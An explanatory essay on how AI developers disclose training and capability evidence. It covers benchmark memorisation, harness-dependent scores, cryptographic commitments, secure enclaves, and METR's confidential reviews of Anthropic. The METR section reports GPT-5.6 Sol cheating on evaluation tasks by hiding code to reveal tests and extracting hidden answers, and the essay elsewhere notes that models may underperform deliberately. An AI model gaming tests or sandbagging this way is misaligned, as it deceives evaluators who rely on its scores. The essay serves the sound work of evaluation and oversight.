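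The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI hasn't corrected it for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. An uncorrected curve would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and some of the apparent stall in pretraining would not be real.

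A score in bits per byte would still depend on the training data. A developer that puts more code into pretraining will probably get a better score on a test made of code, even if its model has improved at nothing else. Raschka expects some future gains to come from this kind of adjustment. Patel and Han had trained their models on different data, so they compared them on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests instead of using log-perplexity, and accepted noisier results. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if the company trains them on other parts of the same codebase.

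The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A small sample makes every figure less precise. But OpenAI used the same test for all the models, so much of the error should affect them alike and is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop in 2026. Such a drop could have occurred if the later models' training data included some of the test code.

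Developers could also adjust their training to get a particular number. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A company close to a limit could stop pretraining early and make up the difference with reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this because badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways the developer didn't intend.

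### Other disclosures, from least to most revealing

Few developers publish log-perplexity, but many publish other figures that reveal something about training. A single benchmark score reveals the least, because a company can reach 80% on a programming test with a larger model, cleaner data, more reinforcement learning or a better harness.

The cost of completing a task reveals a little more, mostly about how the model runs. Suppose a developer charges $0.50 for a task, and the chips it uses rent for $2 an hour. Unless the developer sells at a loss, the task took at most 15 minutes of one chip's time. A rival who also knows how many tokens the model produced can estimate the computation per token, and from that the model's size. The estimate is rough because the price includes an unknown profit margin. The public still has a good reason to want this figure, because many more criminals can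 afford a hacking ability that costs $10 to use than one that costs $100,000.

OpenAI's log-perplexity curve isolates one stage of training, which a benchmark score can't do, but without the amount of compute used, it doesn't show how efficient that stage was.

If a developer publishes a curve of score against compute, a rival can plot its own models on the same axes. A rival that needs ten times as much compute for the same score then knows that a much better method exists and roughly how much finding it would be worth. The slope also shows whether spending more on compute is likely to be worthwhile. The developer can hide some of this information by rescaling the compute axis, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4 report.

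The text of a model's reasoning reveals the most, because a rival can train on it directly without working out the original method. This is why OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. The text contains the results of the training method and not the method itself, so a leading company that already has a strong reasoning model might learn more from a detailed compute curve. For a company that is further behind, the reasoning text is the most useful item on this list.

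The amount of text a developer releases matters as much as the kind. A dozen complete examples of a model's reasoning in a system card let outsiders see how the model checks its work, or whether it plans to deceive anyone, but are far too few to train a competing model. A competitor may be able to collect enough, though, from a product that shows its reasoning to every customer, because that can yield millions of examples. A developer can therefore publish some of its models' reasoning without exposing all of it, although readers have to trust the developer to choose representative examples.

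## Checking capability claims without seeing the training method

When a developer reports that its model scored 80% on a test, readers have to take a lot on trust. Besides the model's ability, the score depends on whether the model saw the problems in training, what software it ran in, and how the testers marked its answers. Each of these last three factors distorted a prominent result in 2026. A developer can describe the software and the marking without revealing anything about training.

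### Problems the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change that has to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

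The bugs and their fixes are public, so developers can easily train models on them by accident. To test for memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Gemini once reproduced both when given only the problem's ID.

OpenAI also had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the fixes should struggle to score much above 84%.

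GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which contain the name that the tests required. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not have caused that rise, since older models could have remembered many of the same fixes, but nobody could rule it out from the scores.

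OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less memorisation. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken too. A developer could help readers by publishing how much its training data overlaps with a benchmark, which would reveal little about the rest of the data. None of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index published this.

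### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The organisation had run the model in two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

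| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Both scores are legitimate. A customer who will use those features may care more about the Provider Adapter's 99.9%, while someone comparing companies needs the Standard score, because that harness is the same for every model.

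The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen. OpenAI had already shown how much the software matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), where it tripled Sol's score without changing the model.

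Naming the harness reveals nothing about how OpenAI trained Astra, but describing it in full might, because the adapter passes along reasoning that OpenAI hides even from ARC Prize.

### Three results from one set of runs

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

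METR then had to decide how to mark the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon magnifies these differences because it is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond any METR tested, and the estimate is an extrapolation.

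Each rule is defensible. Someone worried about what a criminal could do with a model may not care whether it followed the rules, while an employer who wants working software does. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion still relied on the developer's own numbers.

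### What evaluators ask to know

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what a developer could tell outside evaluators in confidence. They divide the information into three levels, which for training data and the company's own tests look like this:

| Level | Training data | The company's own tests |
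|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics included; subjects covered in later training | Statements about the results, including any that conflict |
| Substantial | Proportion of dual-use data; estimate of how much got past the filters | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| Comprehensive | Detailed composition; how the company collected, filtered and generated data; supervised searches of it | Full reports and transcripts |

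Research on viruses is dual-use data, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. If a model doesn't answer questions about viruses, evaluators want to know whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it, because someone could get around a refusal. An evaluator who knows that the developer removed virology papers from the training data has a reason to believe the knowledge is missing, and can look for gaps in the filtering.

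Even the comprehensive level leaves out the model's own architecture. Where the lists mention architecture, they mean the software around the model and its safety filters. Evaluators' needs conflict with secrecy most over data, since Patel and Han's results suggest that it may be the most valuable part of the method. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level on training data.

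A company can partly make up for this by giving evaluators deeper access to the model, such as by showing them the probability it assigns to each token. If the model gives a correct one-token answer a probability of 2%, evaluators can see that directly. Without this access, they would have to ask the question 50 times on average to see the answer once. But researchers have shown that these probabilities can also reveal parts of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers, so sharing them may expose some of the method as well.

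Evaluators sometimes use information about a model's design. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR based its finding of low risk partly on the absence of "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives" since an earlier model. Competitors learn almost nothing from such a statement, but evaluators can use it to judge whether their conclusions about the earlier model still apply. They need evidence from inside the company to verify it.

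### Tests run by outsiders

An outside organisation can write new problems, keep them private and run the model on them itself. The model is then unlikely to have memorised the answers, and the developer can't choose the harness, drop bad runs or change the marking. ARC Prize tested Astra on a set of games it calls Semi-Private. Such a test shows what a particular version of a model scored under known conditions, without the developer having to explain how it trained the model.

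A private test becomes less private each time somebody uses it, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from training on the questions, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one the public gets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that ARC Prize found the released version of o3 weaker than the preview it had tested earlier. It also reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics benchmark, and that the funding became public only after OpenAI announced a record score on it. Readers need to know who paid for a benchmark's problems and who has seen them, even though funding alone doesn't make the benchmark wrong.

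Outsiders can also set the problems and let the developer run the model, which prevents the developer from picking problems that suit its model. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and published its attempts. Readers still had to trust OpenAI's account of how the model had produced the attempts, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that expert review was needed to check whether they were correct.

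A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. The model may have the ability but need better prompts, or it may have underperformed deliberately. Evaluators need time to investigate these possibilities. Charnock and colleagues consider 20 working days the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, following the European Union's code of practice, but report that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

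Outside testers may not be free to publish everything they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same problem is much more serious for outside reviewers who inspect a company's internal documents.

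### Outputs that anyone can check

People can check a software attack, like a mathematical proof, without access to the model. They can run the attack on a copy of the software and see whether it works. If a problem was unsolved, the model can't have memorised the solution. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason to test Anthropic's model on previously undiscovered software flaws. When they tested it on known flaws in Linux, the model sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting them.

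On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Mathematicians could check these manuscripts. In September, the company had claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems without saying which ones, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained they couldn't check such a claim.

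Many of the proofs came with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, which matters because experts would need years to read so many papers. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes.

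A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the announced claim. If a theorem is supposed to cover all fluids but its formal version assumes a special kind of fluid, Lean will still accept the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about a smaller OpenAI release in August, explains that a person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim. OpenAI included a Lean version when it published its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published result was narrower than the announcement. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important.

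Correct proofs are incomplete evidence of the model's ability. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the 4,000. The real success rate could be higher, because the company published only results it considered significant, or lower if reviewers find more errors. OpenAI estimated that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If unsuccessful attempts used as much, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

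Readers also need to know how much help the model had. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI published compute estimates and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but reportedly not the prompts or the model's name. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. This suggests that nobody guided the model while it worked, but a single prompt can still contain the key idea. The prompts are part of the test, so OpenAI could publish them without revealing its training method.

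### Cryptographic commitments

Anthropic published hashes for unfixed flaws that Mythos Preview found. These hashes are cryptographic commitments, which let a company prove later that it had a particular document on a particular date.

The hash function, H, always gives the same code for the same document, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Suppose a company wants to record that its internal model scored 83.4% on a test, but not to announce it yet. If it published only the hash of "83.4%", anyone could hash all 1,001 scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one matched. So the company joins the message, m, to a long random number, r, and publishes

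c = H(r, m).

Later the company reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash c. Until then, an outsider trying to guess r would have about 10^77 possibilities to try if r has 256 binary digits. To cheat, the company would have to find two different messages with the same hash. With a 224-bit hash, this takes about 2^112, or 5 × 10^33, attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 160 million years.

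At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes of reports and attack programs, using the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function. The reports and programs cover flaws in web browsers, a smartphone lock screen, cryptography software and other systems. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Reports and programs are long and hard to guess, so adding a random number before hashing is much less necessary for them than for a test score.

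A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are true. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the files could even be empty. Once Anthropic reveals them, other people can test whether the flaws are real, but not whether the model found them without human help. Fifteen hashes also can't confirm Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws. To support that claim, Anthropic offered a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Its outside contractors reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

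A company can also abuse commitments by committing to many test scores and later revealing only the ones that make it look good. To prevent this, the company has to say in advance what each commitment is for and promise to reveal all of them.

### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, an evaluator sends in encrypted test problems, and a program that both have inspected runs the test and outputs only the score. The chip also signs a hash of the program with a key from its manufacturer, so both sides can confirm which program ran. This keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and prevents the private test problems from leaking to the developer.

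The signature shows that the agreed program produced the score, if the chip is secure and its manufacturer is honest. It doesn't show that the developer loaded its best model. To help check this, the program could also output a hash of the weights, which an inspector could compare with the model the developer uses. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all the parties to be online at the same time.

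A zero-knowledge proof provides a similar check using mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first commits to its weights, then runs the model and proves, without revealing the weights, that they gave a particular answer to a particular question.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, x, and test whether

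A × (B × x) = C × x.

This check takes only 3 × 10^8 multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail it. The checker still sees A and B here, but a zero-knowledge system makes comparable random checks on disguised numbers, so the checker learns only whether the calculation was right.

The developer has to do far more work than the checker, because it must turn the model's whole calculation into a form that supports these checks. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy-preserving tools, including enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, will probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. For example, if proving a calculation took 1,000 times as long as doing it, a one-hour test would take about six weeks to prove.

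Spot checks would cut the time needed from six weeks to about ten hours. The developer could commit to all 10,000 answers from a test, and an outsider could then choose 100 at random for the developer to prove. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be about 0.6% (0.95^100).

Even a perfect proof that a model gave certain answers doesn't rule out that it saw the questions in training. In principle, a developer could prove which data it trained the model on. But training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about three million times as much arithmetic as a test in which it processes 10 million, so the proof would also take far more computation. Fixing the weights before the test is written avoids the need for that proof and takes much less computation. The developer publishes a commitment to its finished weights, an outsider then writes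 new problems, and the developer proves that the model it tested has those weights, which means the model can't have been trained on the problems.

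## Outside reviewers who see confidential evidence and publish conclusions

Cryptography can prove that a particular model gave particular answers, but it can't show why a company's models are improving faster than they used to, or whether the company's argument for their safety is sound. To find out, somebody has to read internal data and question the staff. Companies won't let the public do that, but several have let outside reviewers see the evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions.

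### How a confidential review works

The company and the reviewer first agree on a question and on what the reviewer may see. The company then shares documents and data, answers written questions and arranges interviews. The reviewer drafts a report and sends it to the company, which marks what it wants removed. The reviewer publishes the rest, usually with a note about the removals.

How much the public learns depends largely on what the company may remove from the report and what the reviewer may say about the removals. If the reviewer can't say anything about them, readers can't tell a nearly complete report from one missing its main evidence.

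When METR investigated Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR put this information in a "redaction summary" at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the public version of its report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions. METR could not say that about the material left out of the public report on its investigation of Anthropic.

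### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews.

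METR saw far more than any company tells the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute figures for many areas of training, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and put some topics off limits in the interviews. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It worked largely from data that Anthropic's staff had collected for it.

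METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Recent rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
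| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis. One reasonable choice gives 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

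METR's estimate is higher than the system card's because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR knew three of these models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

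METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this figure and thought that other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025. On the simplest reading, without AI, Anthropic would now be improving at about 1.2 times its earlier rate instead of twice that rate.

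Anthropic's employees rated the help from AI much more highly. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into equal gains for the company. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes on experiments that AI can't speed up. The whole process is then about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). The employees could therefore be right about their own work without contradicting METR's estimate.

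METR listed reasons why the twofold estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high because AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, and messier real-world abilities may be improving more slowly, or because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might be too low because METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The team disagreed internally, although most of those who worked on the project came to accept the estimate. They saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but they weren't confident about that either, since their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail.

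### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary instead. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

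The published benchmark estimate is therefore only part of METR's case, and probably not the strongest part. A reader who doubts it, perhaps because of the 1.1 and 1.4 in the table, can't tell whether the redacted evidence would settle the matter. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

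Outsiders can still learn something from how that judgement changed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so what they saw must have been fairly persuasive. A reviewer could make this more precise by publishing its confidence before and after seeing the evidence. Suppose a team goes from 20% to 80% confident in a conclusion. Its odds have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, so it must have judged the evidence 16 times as likely if the conclusion was true as if it was false. An outsider who began at 10% and trusted the team would move to 64%. Competitors would learn nothing about the evidence itself. But the calculation depends on the team having interpreted the evidence correctly, which outsiders can't check.

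Competitors did learn from the public version that Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in compute and, if METR is right, mostly by using AI in its research. They probably gained little from this, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Claude was increasingly helping to build its successors.

### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, responded to METR on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that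 concerned METR. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also gave both commercial and safety reasons for withholding details. Neither OpenAI nor McCandlish said which omissions the safety reason alone would justify.

The roadmap argument is strong for this investigation because METR asked why models are improving faster. A company can report that a model passed a test without saying how it trained the model, but it's much harder to show why improvement sped up without describing what changed in training. If a new technique had doubled the efficiency of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, for example, the best evidence of the cause would also be the information competitors most wanted.

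The argument is weaker for some conclusions about bottlenecks. Governments need to know whether a shortage of data or chips is likely to slow AI down soon. Anthropic could let METR give a probability for each kind of shortage without revealing how the company got around earlier ones. Even the probabilities would help rivals decide where to invest, but much less than the technical evidence would.

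In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the investigation, Ajeya Cotra explains why reviewers' judgements are not enough. Cotra works at METR but speaks for herself in the piece. She points out that companies don't make standardised claims about AI risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies before anyone knows what a good audit would look like.

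Financial auditors can keep a client's records private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, as METR and Anthropic's researchers did, one team's conclusion is much less reliable. Other researchers might spot a mistake or a better explanation, but only if they can see the evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with what METR found in the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator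 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic was judging whether its models had reached an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

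Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, so the review was clearly useful. But the difference also shows that a company can withhold more than it needs to protect its trade secrets. A competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from knowing that Anthropic's estimate was just under two, with a real chance of being over.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought a redacted report was better than none. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give elected officials the full evidence without revealing it to rivals, if nobody leaked it.

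McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds. Kaplan's 4 December post supplied the company's log-perplexity curve, which is part of what such an analysis needs. But the curve can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI or whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold.

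### How METR's earlier reviews differed

In its earlier reviews, METR mostly checked arguments that Anthropic had already made. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning that the models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR warned that its methods would not have been reliable if a developer had tried to game the review.

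In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version, discussed the redactions, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. That part relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

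METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, METR estimated that such an acceleration was under way.

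Readers could judge the May dispute better than the November findings. In May they could read Anthropic's argument and METR's objections and decide, for example, whether a small survey could support the conclusion. In November METR addressed a more important question, but it built its own case from raw evidence, and Anthropic then removed much of that evidence.

METR used another set of rules for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to METR, as relayed in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company got a private report and approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for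 their approval.

Companies could withdraw from that exercise at any point and for any reason, so a company that expected a damaging result could leave. METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

### Independence and continued access

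METR does not accept payment for this work and relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But companies give it free tokens for running their models, and it uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. In the Anthropic investigation, it used most of the tokens to analyse data.

METR depends on companies more for access than for tokens. Without access it would have no confidential evidence to review, and reviewers write knowing that a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next. The May review is encouraging, because METR published an unfavourable verdict and Anthropic gave METR access to its records again three months later. But METR is prominent and well funded, and a small group that needed one company's cooperation to survive would find such a verdict harder to publish.

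The timing of the November report added another conflict of interest. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could be the largest ever. Investors may be attracted by news of rapid progress and might be put off by news of a coming bottleneck. A company that can redact any non-public information could remove only the bad news. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and METR was free to publish its overall view of the bottlenecks. But outsiders cannot compare that view with the evidence.

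Reviewers also create a security risk for the companies they study. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves, including competitors, and may have weaker defences than the developers. A leak could reveal the training methods that the redactions were meant to protect. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks in an August security update. In March somebody stole a key to its accounts for public models and used up a lot of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security.

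### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish says METR's acceleration study began well before this commitment and was separate from it. Embedded evaluators can look for evidence themselves, whereas METR's acceleration team had to request data from Anthropic and might not have known what to ask for.

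A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

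These terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had in either of its other two large assessments of 2026:

| | What a company may remove | What METR may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public information about itself | METR notes removals it considers highly relevant |
| Anthropic acceleration study | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
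| Embedded team at Anthropic | Only information in narrowly defined categories | METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides |

Anthropic has also given up any veto over the embedded team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still redact some categories of information, including the three kinds it keeps off limits, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Data on research efficiency or future bottlenecks doesn't obviously belong to any of those three, so METR might have been able to publish much more of its November report under these rules. That depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture" and what else it can redact. METR can embarrass the company by objecting to a redaction, but can't force it to restore the text.

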